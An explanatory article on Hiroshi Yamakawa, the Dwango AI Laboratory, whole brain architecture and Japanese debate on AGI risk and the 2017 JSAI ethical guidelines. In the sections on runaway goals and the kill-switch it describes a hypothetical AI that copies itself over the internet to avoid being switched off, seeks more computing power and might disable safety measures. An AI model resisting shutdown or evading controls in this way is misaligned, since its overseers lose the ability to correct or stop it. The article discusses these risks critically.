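# Hiroshi Yamakawa and the Dwango AI Laboratory in early Japanese discussion of AGI safety

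## Who is Hiroshi Yamakawa, and why did Dwango fund research on general AI?

Hiroshi Yamakawa (born 1965) is a Japanese AI researcher who directed the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Tokyo from October 2014 to March 2019. Dwango is an internet company whose main business at the time was Niconico, a video-sharing site where users comment on the videos. The laboratory worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Yamakawa's approach was to use the brain as a rough guide to its design. During the same period, he chaired the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes this approach, and edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). He also argued publicly that AGI could endanger humanity.

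AGI means AI that can learn to solve many kinds of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. The AI in practical use in the 2010s was specialised, and the designers of a go program or a self-driving car built a lot of knowledge about that one task into it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told a Tokyo audience in 2015 that a general system could learn to drive trucks and motorcycles as well as cars, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report on the event in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. In *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* (2016), an article on learning generality from the brain, Yamakawa wrote that AGI is not a bundle of specialised programs, cannot do everything from the start, and does not learn from a blank slate. He left consciousness out of the definition because it is hard to test for.

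Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in intellectual ability. The singularity is the supposed point or period at which AI improves itself or its successors so fast that society changes in unpredictable ways. In Dentsu-ho's *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* (August 2015), Yamakawa said he expected it to last several years or even decades, because he thought progress would speed up in stages while humans were still taking part in it. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Yamakawa's example was a childcare machine, which would have to understand the child's feelings.

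### From physics to the whole brain seminar

Yamakawa liked both physics and psychology at school and chose physics at university. In the AI he encountered there in the 1980s, programmers described the world in symbols and tried to build intelligence by manipulating them. He "could not accept" this, he said in a long 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on existential risks (*Full Transcript*). Neural networks changed his mind. He took them up in 1989 for his doctorate at the University of Tokyo, and around 1990 he turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. He wanted to know how people form their own sense of values. He completed his thesis, "Intelligent System Based on Reinforcement Learning", in 1992. Chris Watkins in Britain had introduced Q-learning, now a standard reinforcement learning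 method, at about the same time, but Yamakawa didn't learn of it until some two years later.

He spent the next 22 years at Fujitsu Laboratories. His work there included autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their input and reconstruct it, but in 1994 he got only as far as a rudimentary model. In the later 1990s he became interested in what he called creative intelligence, which he later identified with recursive self-improvement, the process behind the singularity. He did not discover until the late 2000s that other people had been writing about it for years. Around 2007 he joined a project with the research institute RIKEN that used neuroscience experiments on shogi, or Japanese chess, to study intuition.

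Yamakawa traced his AGI activities in Japan to the AGI-12 conference, which he attended in Oxford in 2012. The following summer, he, Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo began to discuss whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible. The three held their first open seminar on "whole brain architecture" on 19 December 2013. By April 2017 its Facebook group had more than 4,300 members.

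### A shogi tournament and a long-term investment

Dwango became interested in AGI through the Den-o-sen, an event it ran in which professional shogi players faced computer programs. Shogi is harder for a computer than chess because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In the team matches of 2013 and 2014, five professionals met five programs each year, and the programs won seven games, lost two and drew one, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's 2015 survey of research fields, *研究開発の俯瞰報告書*. Nobuo Kawakami, who had founded Dwango in 1997 and was then its chairman, organised the event. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Kawakami began to think about opening an AI laboratory as he watched the professionals find it increasingly hard to win. In 2014 Kawakami attended the third session of the whole brain seminar. Yamakawa then received an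 offer, and the laboratory opened that October.

Dwango did not expect the laboratory to earn money soon. Yamakawa called it a long-term investment and conceded in 2017 that AGI was still a technical goal with no direct economic benefit. He told Dentsu-ho that the laboratory was founded to help leave behind AI that would assist the next generation. Dwango could still benefit sooner, since he also described the laboratory as a "flagship" that would attract talented people and build ties with universities.

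Yamakawa also said that Japan must not be left behind. He pointed out that Google could invest its advertising profits heavily in AI because every gain in accuracy made the advertising more profitable. Japan had few companies with a business of that kind. Its engineers had done well with specialised skills such as face recognition, but deep learning was replacing these with systems that recognised objects in general. This concern explains why Yamakawa welcomed Dwango's money, but he did not give it as Kawakami's reason for funding the research. The account of Kawakami's motives comes from Yamakawa, who got the job.

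### How whole brain architecture works

Yamakawa's technical argument started from a distinction between two kinds of intelligence. "Adult" intelligence, as he called it, is planning and logical thought. Programmers had been writing it into software since the 1950s, because it works on symbols that people understand. "Child" intelligence is what infants acquire without being told, such as recognising a cup or reaching for it, and nobody can explain it well enough to program it. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, finally gave machines this second kind.

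The remaining task was to join the two, and Yamakawa argued that anyone trying to build a general system would have to do this. The wider the range of tasks a system faces, the less data it has for each. If it has no time to gather more, it cannot learn a new task from examples and must reason from what it already knows. But a trained network holds its knowledge as patterns of numbers, whereas traditional reasoning programs need symbols. An AGI would have to translate one into the other or learn to reason with the patterns directly.

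The human brain was the only general intelligence Yamakawa knew of to learn from. Whole brain architecture is an engineering approach to building AGI by joining machine learning modules in a layout roughly based on the brain's. Engineers first match parts of the brain to existing methods. Deep learning corresponds to much of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Local circuits in the neocortex have nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere but take on different functions depending on the signals they receive, much as an AGI would acquire its abilities through learning. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the perceptron, a simple neural network, corresponds to the cerebellum. The engineers then connect the modules along the brain's main pathways.

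In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) set out a later, more formal version of the method. He explained that a plan showing only large organs is too coarse to reproduce behaviour, while one that includes the chemistry inside each neuron is too complicated to design and would take too much computation to run. He chose a middle level of detail, whose smallest unit is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place.

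At this level the designers draw two diagrams. An anatomical diagram shows groups of neurons and the bundles of fibres between them, and a second diagram assigns each group a job in a computer program. In the basal ganglia, for instance, one set of neurons in the striatum becomes the component that calculates the value of possible actions. The dopamine signal from another area becomes an error signal, which measures how far off the system's prediction of reward was. A programmer who knows little neuroscience can write software from the second diagram. Reviewers then check that the diagrams match the findings of neuroscience and that the software matches the diagrams.

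Yamakawa saw two practical advantages in modeling AI on the brain. There are far too many ways of combining learning programs to try them all, and the brain's layout narrows the search. Using that layout as a shared plan lets many groups build parts separately and still fit them together. He also believed that a brain-like AI would be easier to align with human values.

The approach depends on the hypothesis that a set of modules with well-defined functions can do what the brain does. In 2017 Yamakawa supposed "for argument's sake" that a third of the work was complete. In 2021 he wrote that scientists had described the operating principles of only a few brain regions, so the function assigned to a component was often an informed guess. Programs built from separate diagrams also tended to handle only the tasks those diagrams assumed. Developers would have to merge these programs to get a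 system that could handle new problems, and most of that merging had not yet been done. By then the research programme was well organised, but its central hypothesis had not been tested.

### The laboratory, WBAI and the closure of 2019

Yamakawa and his colleagues turned the seminar into a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), in August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) lists WBAI's activities as seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and software platforms for other researchers. Its official mission was "to promote the open development of whole brain architecture", and it aimed to make human-friendly AGI a public good. Yamakawa feared that this purpose would be lost if private interests took over the work. WBAI aimed to achieve AGI by around 2030.

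Yamakawa said that WBAI promoted the research as a whole, while the Dwango laboratory supported WBAI and also developed the technology itself. The laboratory's small teams studied intuitive physics, the understanding of how objects behave that a child develops from birth without being taught, following work by Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT. In April 2016 about 150 people took part in the laboratory's hackathon on Life in Silico, a simulated environment for training and testing AI agents. The division was less clear in practice, since Yamakawa led both bodies, the laboratory housed WBAI's office, and Matsuo and Ichisugi were visiting researchers at the laboratory. A blogger loosely connected with the laboratory, in *Thought on Architecture* (2015), described its function at the end of its first year as "promotive", a place where AGI researchers could meet.

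Kawakami stepped down as chairman of Dwango in December 2017 but stayed on as a director and chief technology officer (Hodgkins, 2017, *Dwango Chairman Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down, Takes Up New Position as Director*). The laboratory closed in March 2019, when its parent company was in a slump. Dwango remained involved in machine learning to some extent, and members of another of its groups, Dwango Media Village, attended a large AI conference in New York in February 2020 (Dwango Media Village, 2020, *Attending the International Conference AAAI2020*). It is unclear whether that group inherited anything from Yamakawa's laboratory.

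After its host closed, WBAI continued in an office lent by a robotics start-up. *Activity Report for 2019* (Shimizu, 2019) announced that Yamakawa had joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo that summer to study world models, the internal pictures a system builds of its surroundings from experience. He remained chairman of WBAI.

### The debate in Japan, 2014 to 2017

Researchers and journalists in Japan speak of a "third AI boom", the first two having faded. Yamakawa dated its start to around 2014, the year his laboratory opened. The idea of the singularity had reached the general public a little earlier through *The 2045 Problem*, a 2012 book by Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University. More than 600 people attended a "Singularity Summit" that the magazine *WIRED* held in Tokyo in September 2015, with the economy ministry as co-host. Matsuda told them that the United States, Europe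 and Japan were investing in research in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, and that Japan would lose if this continued. Yamakawa, who also spoke, argued that AI experts could not think of everything themselves and that people from many fields should develop AGI in an open community, Dentsu-ho reported.

The first big worry was that AI would take people's jobs. Yamakawa recalled that when journalists asked about this, specialists used to answer that there were almost no such cases. In 2015 it became acceptable to say that AI could take jobs, and open discussion began. Around 2016 people turned to what a machine should do in a moral dilemma, such as when a self-driving car cannot avoid hitting someone, and by 2017 to whether humans could understand and control AI. The fear for jobs remained, and the foreword to *AI白書 2017* (2017), a white paper from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA),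 treated it as one of several misunderstandings that might keep companies from using AI and leave the market to foreign competitors.

The government mostly wanted to promote AI, but it also began to consider rules. From 2015 the ministries responsible for the economy, science and communications all took positions on AI development. AIST opened an AI research centre in May 2015, and Yamakawa was one of its visiting researchers. In March 2017 the communications ministry held a two-day international forum at the University of Tokyo to discuss guidelines for AI development. About 200 people attended, and the speakers included Edward Felten from the White House science office and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. The officials drafting Japan's guidelines therefore heard directly from people concerned with existential risk.

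Matsuo had chaired an ethics committee at JSAI since 2014. In September 2015, the society recognised a special interest group on AGI, SIG-AGI, which Yamakawa had set up chiefly with Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics. By the end of 2017, more than 2,000 people had joined its Facebook group, according to *AGI in Japan, 2017* (2017). SIG-AGI's first published report was about the social risks of AGI. In *汎用人工知能と社会* ("AGI and society"), Sakurai (2015) called AGI very useful but warned that machines were certain to win a race against people, who would lose jobs as a result. Sakurai proposed that AGI researchers and social scientists redesign society together.

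## What dangers did Yamakawa see in AGI, and what did he propose?

Sakurai warned mainly about jobs. Yamakawa worried about jobs too, but when the Future of Life Institute asked him on 5 April 2017 for the greatest risk of AGI, he answered that more and more decision-makers would gain the ability to wipe out humanity. He made his fullest argument about extinction in that interview. In an August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, he had spoken more about AI escaping human control.

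### The growing number of destructive actors

Yamakawa began his 2017 argument with technology in general, saying that any technology that makes people more capable also makes them more dangerous to one another. He asked his interviewers to imagine a large field where everyone has a weapon no more dangerous than a bamboo spear. People there may kill each other, but they are very unlikely to kill everybody. He then described a very small room with bombs in it, where it makes no difference who sets one off. In the room, the weapons are stronger and the people are closer together. Yamakawa thought that distance had originally been humanity's greatest defence and that technology had taken much of it away.

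The number of people who could each destroy everyone also matters. Ten can watch and trust each other, but Yamakawa said that trusting 10 billion was "beyond our ability to comprehend".

Yamakawa acknowledged that defences improve too, but they tend to come after someone has used new technology to build a weapon. He concluded that there would inevitably be periods when humanity's power to destroy itself exceeded its power to prevent this. AI would add to the danger by speeding up science and technology. For example, many countries could easily acquire fleets of intercontinental missiles, and someone could use nanotechnology or a new substance to kill on a huge scale.

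Finally, advanced AIs could become decision-makers themselves, adding to the number of actors. In August 2015, Yamakawa had described how this might happen without anyone planning it. People would choose whether to let AI decide, but they would always be tempted to because it was more efficient. Stock traders already left final decisions to programs because humans were too slow. He thought society would have to agree before AI made decisions that affected outsiders, as in company management, trials and driving.

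This argument doesn't depend on AI being hostile or even very intelligent, which makes it harder to dismiss than a story about a robot revolt. Its weak point is the inference that powerful weapons will become widely available. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and only nine states have them, so defence can lag behind attack for decades without the weapons spreading to everyone. Yamakawa's argument also depends on AI making mass destruction cheap and easy, and he gave examples of this but little evidence.

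### The half-life of humanity

Yamakawa suggested that one could calculate a "half-life" for humanity from the number of actors able to destroy it and the share who would want to. He mentioned a model with 10 million people but gave no formula or result. The reconstruction that follows uses an invented probability.

Suppose that N actors have the power to destroy humanity and that each has the same small chance p of using it in a given year. The chance that none of them does so that year is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np) when p is small. The chance that humanity survives for t years is then e^(−Npt). This falls to one half when

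t = ln 2 / (Np) ≈ 0.69 / (Np)

If p is one in a billion, the half-life is about 69 million years with 10 actors, about 69 years with 10 million, and about 25 days with 10 billion. For the half-life to be 69 years with 10 billion actors, each would have to be a thousand times less likely to act.

The calculation assumes that the actors decide independently, that their number and intentions stay the same, and that nobody stops them. If others foiled 99% of attempts, the half-life with 10 billion actors would rise from 25 days to about seven years. The assumption of independence is doubtful for AIs. A thousand copies of one program might all make the same choice, so counting them as separate actors would be misleading.

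Yamakawa saw part of this problem. He said that the calculation would also have to consider how many people would try to stop the button from being pushed, that it could become very complicated, and that he was "not sure how valuable it would be". Later in the interview, he still called for several methods of calculating the existential risk from AGI. One possibility was to use the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien life. It might indicate how long intelligent species last, but he found the answer gloomy and of little help in deciding what to do. Counting the actors who might push the button at least suggests what to change, since people can try to reduce the number of such actors, weaken their motives or lower their chances of success.

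### Runaway goals, misuse and inequality

In August 2015 Yamakawa had been more concerned with what an AI might do in pursuit of a harmless goal, a point he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. For example, an AI told to win at chess can't go on accumulating knowledge if its power is cut, so it would use the internet to copy itself elsewhere. It may also seek more computing power. These steps are only means of winning at chess, but they can become goals of their own, and aggression towards humans might emerge in the process. Yamakawa concluded that it was dangerous to treat AI as an ordinary tool and just give it a goal.

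Yamakawa did not think disaster was certain. The interviewer asked about the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who had imagined a world war between people who want humanity to make way for AI and people who put human survival first. Yamakawa found this rather unrealistic because it assumed that a superintelligence was bound to destroy humanity, but he said the possible damage was too great to ignore. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the need to design an AI's values and contain it. He thought researchers could make this kind of risk small enough if they worked out how to control AI before it surpassed humans. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) again starts from his worry about self-preservation.

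People could also do great harm with an AI that worked exactly as intended. In 2015, Yamakawa compared this danger to those of nuclear technology and biotechnology. When asked in 2017 how likely bad outcomes were, he put the chance at practically 100% if small ones were included, such as a company losing money. He expected the largest losses to come from existential catastrophe, international war and misuse.

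Inequality was his most immediate concern, and he saw it as a possible cause of war. In 2015 he predicted that countries whose AI could develop new technology would grow faster than the rest. In 2017 he added that people and organisations able to use AI would become far more productive, while the work of others would lose value. Economic hardship would turn people against the system and create "a breeding ground for war and strife". He suggested a basic income as a remedy, which in Japan might be 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month per person, or $700 to $800 by his conversion. His concern about inequality also fits his main argument, since angry and desperate people are more likely to use a destructive weapon if they have one.

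Yamakawa hoped for what he called a "soft" singularity. In 2015 he said that, ideally, people would notice one day that the singularity was already over and that more of them were living without having to work.

### How soon did he expect it?

Around 2011 or 2012, Yamakawa estimated in a survey by Bostrom and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that human-level AGI would arrive in 2023, which it did not. WBAI's target of about 2030 was an average of estimates by people involved in the organisation, though in 2017 Yamakawa still thought AGI might come sooner. He acknowledged that an organisation promoting AGI would not announce that it was a hundred years away, so the target also reflected what WBAI was trying to achieve.

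Yamakawa thought AI might go from matching one person to matching all of humanity combined in "a few days or a few months". The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil had predicted that it would reach the first level by 2029 and the second around 2045. In shogi, one or a few programmers working steadily had needed only a few years to take programs from the level of the top players to well beyond it. Yamakawa expected AGI to attract much more investment. It could also do AI research itself, so its makers could soon have large numbers of artificial researchers working around the clock. He allowed that a bottleneck, such as the electricity needed to run them, could slow this down.

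By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, as Yamakawa had expected. But his forecast of days or months was for an AI that can do the whole job, so research that people and AI still share doesn't test it. Such shared research is closer to the gradual speed-up he had described in 2015. He did not mention that if AI does some parts of research much better than others, the parts it does badly can hold up the rest.

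### Was it too early to work on safety?

The Future of Life Institute put two opposing views to Yamakawa. Andrew Ng, then described as chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It is hard to design safety mechanisms for an AGI if nobody knows how it will be built. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had replied that the world was in effect spending billions to move people to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe.

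Yamakawa said it was "not at all too early". He argued that technology was advancing exponentially while people's intuition was closer to linear, and that people also suffered from normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will stay fine because they have been fine so far. These arguments explain why people might start too late, but they don't answer Ng's point about the unknown design. Yamakawa's own research offered a better reply, because WBAI was proposing a particular design for AGI, and researchers could study its safety before anyone finished building it.

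He also planned a series on "Singularity and AI" for JSAI's journal, to begin in the July 2017 issue, in which specialists would discuss the subject calmly and from a technical viewpoint.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on AI ethics, in December 2016 and the second a year later. According to *IEEE Global Initiativeの活動について*, Ema's (2018) presentation on the project to a Japanese government council, both versions had a chapter on the safety and benefits of AGI and superintelligence. Ema and Nagakura (2018) explain in *IEEE "Ethically Aligned Design"* that they sorted the second version's 13 chapters into six themes and organised workshops in Japan with invited guests. Yamakawa gave a talk on the AGI chapter at one of the workshops.

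### Would a brain-like AI be safer?

Yamakawa's first safeguard was the design of the AI itself. He said in 2017 that an AGI modelled on the brain would more easily acquire human behaviour and values, and that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with even if it became more intelligent than them. In 2015 he had mentioned a conference where an ethics specialist told him that human morality contains contradictions and so is hard to write down logically. A machine that could learn human values much as people do would help if programmers can't write them down.

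But a human-like AI could still be dangerous. The people holding the bombs in Yamakawa's own picture of the small room have human brains too. A brain-like AI might understand its makers very well and still have goals they don't share. Whole brain architecture also copies only the brain's general layout, and it is unclear how much of human morality depends on that layout. His claim was plausible for communication, but he had no working system to test it on.

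He also acknowledged in August 2015 that the likeness might not last. If his approach succeeded, the first human-level AGI should resemble the brain, but the successors that AI designed would not necessarily do so. If his later forecast of days or months was right, the safety advantage could disappear almost as soon as people needed it. He proposed no way to preserve it in either interview.

Yamakawa (2024) offered a possible answer years later in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"). He no longer expected humans to keep superintelligence under control. He proposed that an AGI that thought like a human, but nearly as fast as a superintelligence, could help humans and superintelligence trust each other. On this view, the successors need not resemble the brain, as long as one brain-like system remains to mediate. That system would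 still have to be trustworthy.

The argument depends on brain-like AGI arriving first. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large models trained on huge amounts of text and other data, and their developers did not build them from a plan of the brain.

### Open development and control

Yamakawa wanted AGI to be developed openly so that it would remain a public good. He said in 2017 that if many people built it together, it would be difficult for it to become "someone's" project. In 2015, he had told Dentsu-ho that WBAI also planned to publish technical information so that specialists in ethics, economics and other fields could join the discussion.

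Open development seems to conflict with Yamakawa's main fear. If the danger comes from the number of actors with destructive power, publishing the design of a very powerful technology could increase that number. Keeping it in one laboratory would leave fewer actors but give them enormous power over everyone else. Open development is a remedy for monopoly and inequality, but it could increase the risk of extinction.

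Yamakawa did not discuss this conflict directly in either interview. He came closest at the end of the 2017 interview, when he predicted that humanity would set up international controls on superhuman AI, including guidelines for its development and standards for its use. Some AIs would monitor others, and the United Nations, governments and companies would together keep AI as a whole under control. He hoped that Japan would become a trusted adviser on managing AI, and that a genius who somehow completed AGI overnight would consult Japan.

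So the design could be open while its use was regulated. This might work if running an AGI took so much computing power that the authorities could find the machines. If it ran on ordinary computers, anyone could take the published design and ignore the rules. Openness would let more people check the work, but Yamakawa doubted that 10 billion people could monitor one another. In a later talk, summarised in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he suggested that friendly AIs might manage catastrophic technologies on humanity's behalf. Fewer people would then have access to those technologies, but humanity would have to trust the AIs completely.

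He also suggested a more immediate safeguard, a network kill-switch. The programme of the communications ministry's forum lists him on a panel about the risks of networked AI on 14 March 2017. The panellists discussed how autonomy makes an AI, like a human subordinate, both more useful and riskier, and Yamakawa suggested the kill-switch as one way to limit the autonomy of AI running in the internet cloud.

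The kill-switch could stop a faulty or misused program. It would be much less reliable against the chess AI in Yamakawa's example from Omohundro, which had copied itself elsewhere because someone might turn it off. According to Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa's colleague Yuji Ichisugi warned at the *WIRED* event in September 2015 that a runaway AI more intelligent than humans might disable every safety measure. The kill-switch is therefore most useful before AI reaches the level that worried Yamakawa most.

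### Space settlement and EcSIA

Yamakawa said in 2017 that humanity could greatly reduce existential risk by living across an area much wider than the range of its weapons, and he wanted to use AI to advance space exploration. He connected this with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that humanity faced a dangerous period before it spread into space. However, Yamakawa expected AGI by about 2030, and no settlement beyond Earth was likely to be self-sufficient by then. The range of weapons might also increase as spacecraft improved.

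Yamakawa's picture of a good future on Earth was the "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" (EcSIA), an idea he dated to July 2015. Augmented humans and various public AIs would live together in a society too large and complex for any human to understand completely. Humans would still control its basic direction, and everyone would get a proper share of its wealth.

EcSIA would balance the happiness of all humans against the survival of humanity. That August, Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that these goals conflict. People may be happier if they are all alike and get on well, but a uniform group can easily die out. A species needs diversity to survive, although being different is not always comfortable for an individual. He wanted advanced AI to work out the balance. In 2017 he added that diversity requires sacrifice because nobody knows beforehand which choices will lead to survival.

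Yamakawa explained clearly why an AI with only one of these goals could go wrong. An AI that pursued only happiness might make everyone the same, and one that pursued only survival might make many people miserable. But he did not say how much happiness to give up for a small improvement in the odds of survival, or who should decide. It is also hard to see how humans could tell whether a system they didn't understand was following their directions. Diversity protects against a disease or mistake that affects one kind of person or machine, but not against a weapon that kills all of them.

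The published versions differ on how much authority the superintelligence would have. In the full transcript, it balances the two goals under its "purview", which suggests supervision. The shorter version, published eleven days later as the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), has "support" instead. In his 2019 paper, Yamakawa returned to how such a society could keep the peace.

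### Japanese attitudes and the survival of intelligence

The Future of Life Institute also asked whether people in Japan saw AI differently from people in the West. Yamakawa replied that people everywhere are more alike than different, but he pointed to the traditional Japanese belief that spirits, or *kami*, live in all things, which leaves the boundary between humans, other living things and robots relatively unclear. Cartoon robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon live alongside people. He expected humans and AI to combine in new ways, and thought the resulting diversity would improve the chances of survival. Friendly cartoon robots may help to explain why people welcome automation, but they are weak evidence of how the Japanese public judged the risks of AGI.

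Yamakawa also went further than the goals of EcSIA. As "a very personal view", he said that intelligence itself was worth preserving. If humans lived with intelligent extraterrestrials, they would come to care about the extraterrestrials' survival too, and might eventually value the survival of intelligence more than that of their own species. If humanity's purpose was to spread intelligence through space, AIs, genetically modified beings, or microbes that later evolved into intelligent species could carry it on. He imagined sending out hibernating organisms like water bears, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions, and leaving a record for future creatures to read, "for our honor".

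Yamakawa said that existential risk could then fall dramatically, but much of the reduction comes from changing what counts as survival. If every human died and an AI lived on, intelligence would have survived, but EcSIA would have failed in both of its goals. He acknowledged that this would literally mean "abandoning humanity", although he thought humanity might continue in another form, for instance by uploading itself into AI. Ichisugi had taken the opposite view in 2015, arguing that artificial beings lack the resilience of living things and would probably perish, so humanity could not rely on AI as its successor and had to remain in control of it.

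## What did the JSAI guidelines and the Asilomar Principles of 2017 say, and what was his part in them?

Yamakawa proposed his remedies in his own name. Two sets of shared rules for AI came out in early 2017, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles in January and JSAI's ethical guidelines in February. Yamakawa edited JSAI's journal and spoke at its public debates on ethics, but the society's records from those years do not show that he drafted the guidelines, and they contain even less evidence of any part in the Asilomar Principles.

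### From a journal cover to a code of ethics

The cover of JSAI's journal for January 2014 showed a robot that looked like a young woman, with a broom in one hand and a cable in her back. Many people called the picture sexist. The society set up its ethics committee later that year. In comments sent to the committee in 2017, a member of the public wrote that it had begun with the cover dispute and asked it to sort out its position on freedom of expression. Matsuo, the committee's chairman, said that the society's president at the time, Hitoshi Matsubara, had set it up because the public was paying more attention to AI. Both accounts are in JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), a detailed report on a public discussion held that May.

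The committee's list of meetings starts on 15 December 2014. Matsuo recalled that the members argued repeatedly about what the ethics of AI was and could not even agree on what AI was. They decided to start with something easier, the ethics of researchers. According to slides from June 2016, the committee was also motivated by a fear that someone outside the field would soon publish something like "three laws of AI" without thinking it through, and that politicians or marketing departments would use it.

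The committee presented a draft code of ten articles, all about researchers, at the society's annual conference on 6 June 2016. Shun Tutiya, a philosopher on the panel, argued in his slides that AI researchers should not yet lecture anyone on the ethics of AI, because they hadn't decided what responsibility they bore for their results. He wanted a code that would work like the Hippocratic oath and show that researchers were not a cult. He also advised them not to promise what they couldn't do.

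The committee then collected comments online. It also heard from ethics specialists and from the society's editorial committee, and produced a new version in December 2016, according to Matsuo (2017). Matsuo told the audience in May that the board had rejected the text once before approving it. JSAI announced the approval on 28 February 2017.

### What the nine articles required

Most of the final text is typical of a professional code. Members are to contribute to the peace, safety and welfare of humanity (Article 1), obey the law and not use AI to harm others (2), respect privacy (3), and try to make AI available to everyone fairly (4). They are to make no false claims about their work and explain its limits (6), and to listen to the public and keep improving their skills (8). Matsuo said that the guidelines stated the obvious. He wanted to assure the public that researchers were not mad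 scientists.

Under Article 5, members recognise their responsibility for keeping AI safe and under control whenever they develop or use it, and try to give users proper information and warnings. The June draft had no article on control. Article 5 is the closest to Yamakawa's worry about AI escaping human control, but it does not distinguish between a faulty program and a superintelligence, and it gives no method for dealing with either.

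Article 7 requires members to examine the effects of the AI they have developed and to warn society of potential dangers. It sets no threshold for how likely or how serious a danger must be. A researcher who thought AGI might end humanity could cite Article 7 as a reason to speak out. Researchers who found the idea far-fetched could instead cite Article 6, on unclear claims, as a reason to keep quiet.

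The June draft of Article 4 ruled out discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. In the final Japanese text, members are asked only to take care not to discriminate. The final guidelines do not mention sex, although the society had faced complaints about sexism three years earlier.

The board also weakened many of the duties. Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, a committee member, explained in May 2017 that the board had replaced wording such as "should" with "endeavour to" so that the articles would not be obligations. Foreign readers could easily miss this, because the English translation, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is often stricter than the original.

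| Subject | Draft of June 2016 | Final Japanese text | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code as a whole | Researchers vow to obey it | Members try to act by it | Members "shall undertake and comply" |
| Threats to human safety | Must eliminate them | Endeavour to eliminate them | "Need to eliminate" them |
| Misuse by others | Must demand an explanation and, without a good one, prevent it | Endeavour to take preventive measures | Will make efforts to prevent it |
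| People who report misuse | Must not suffer for it | Members endeavour to see that they do not suffer | Shall suffer no loss |
| Potential dangers | Must warn society | Must warn society | Must warn society |

The board's revision left the duty to warn intact, but nobody would check whether members fulfilled it. Matsuo wrote that the committee had no immediate plan to screen manuscripts or research projects against the guidelines, though it would reconsider if most members and most of the public wanted a practical procedure. In May he said that the guidelines did not restrict research at all. Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, another committee member, also did not see them as regulation, but he thought they should weigh on researchers' minds because it was wrong to do research thinking only of papers and business.

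The committee has continued to comment on AI. JSAI lists a message on large generative models from April 2023 and recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary, dated 13 June 2026. It lists no revision of the guidelines among the committee's announcements from 2021 to 2026.

### The dispute over Article 9

Article 9 is unusual in requiring that an AI be able to keep the guidelines, just as JSAI's members do, before it can become a member of society or something equivalent. Matsuo explained that the rule applies recursively, so an AI built by an advanced AI would have to keep the guidelines too. He compared this with the Three Laws of Robotics, which govern robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

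Taken literally, the rule would require an AI to improve its own abilities constantly, as Article 8 requires of members. Such self-improvement is the main thing that people who fear the singularity want to prevent. The committee had written the first eight articles for human professionals, who improve slowly and within limits, and then applied them to machines unchanged.

The English version also shifts the meaning. The Japanese sets a test of ability that an AI would have to pass before joining society. The English reads "AI must abide by the policies described above", which sounds more like an order to a machine.

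JSAI held a public discussion on the guidelines in Nagoya on 24 May 2017, and about half the audience came from outside the society. The guest was Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of the IEEE's initiative on AI ethics. She praised the guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary. But she had doubts about Article 9. She asked how people could build a machine that behaves like a human when they do not fully understand human intelligence, and how they could hold an AI responsible for a decision when humans had supplied its data and algorithms. She also asked whether AI was to be an equal, a servant or a superior.

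She said the article might be a double standard. People expect a machine to be rational and moral, and to answer for its decisions as a person would, but no machine can yet bear responsibility. If the guidelines made AI a member of society, they would have to give it duties and responsibilities too, and she thought the committee had not considered this.

Matsuo replied that the article was meant to puzzle people. He expected readers to ask whether an AI could follow ethical guidelines, and so become interested in the technology and in ethics. Like Yamakawa, he pointed to Japanese culture, which he said made it easy to imagine living with robots.

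Nishida, who had pushed for Article 9, gave a practical reason for it. AI was beginning to make decisions about people's lives in self-driving cars and about their property in trading. Because the laws and customs for preventing harm apply to dealings between humans, he thought it made sense to give AI some social or legal standing, rather like a company's.

The novelist Satoshi Hase, also on the committee, said they had chosen the human standard because nobody could yet define a higher one. He said the committee might rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people or could avoid serious errors in human thinking. Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo denied that the committee had taken any position on whether AI was equal, inferior or superior to humans. He said that society as a whole should decide that, and that the article only raised the question.

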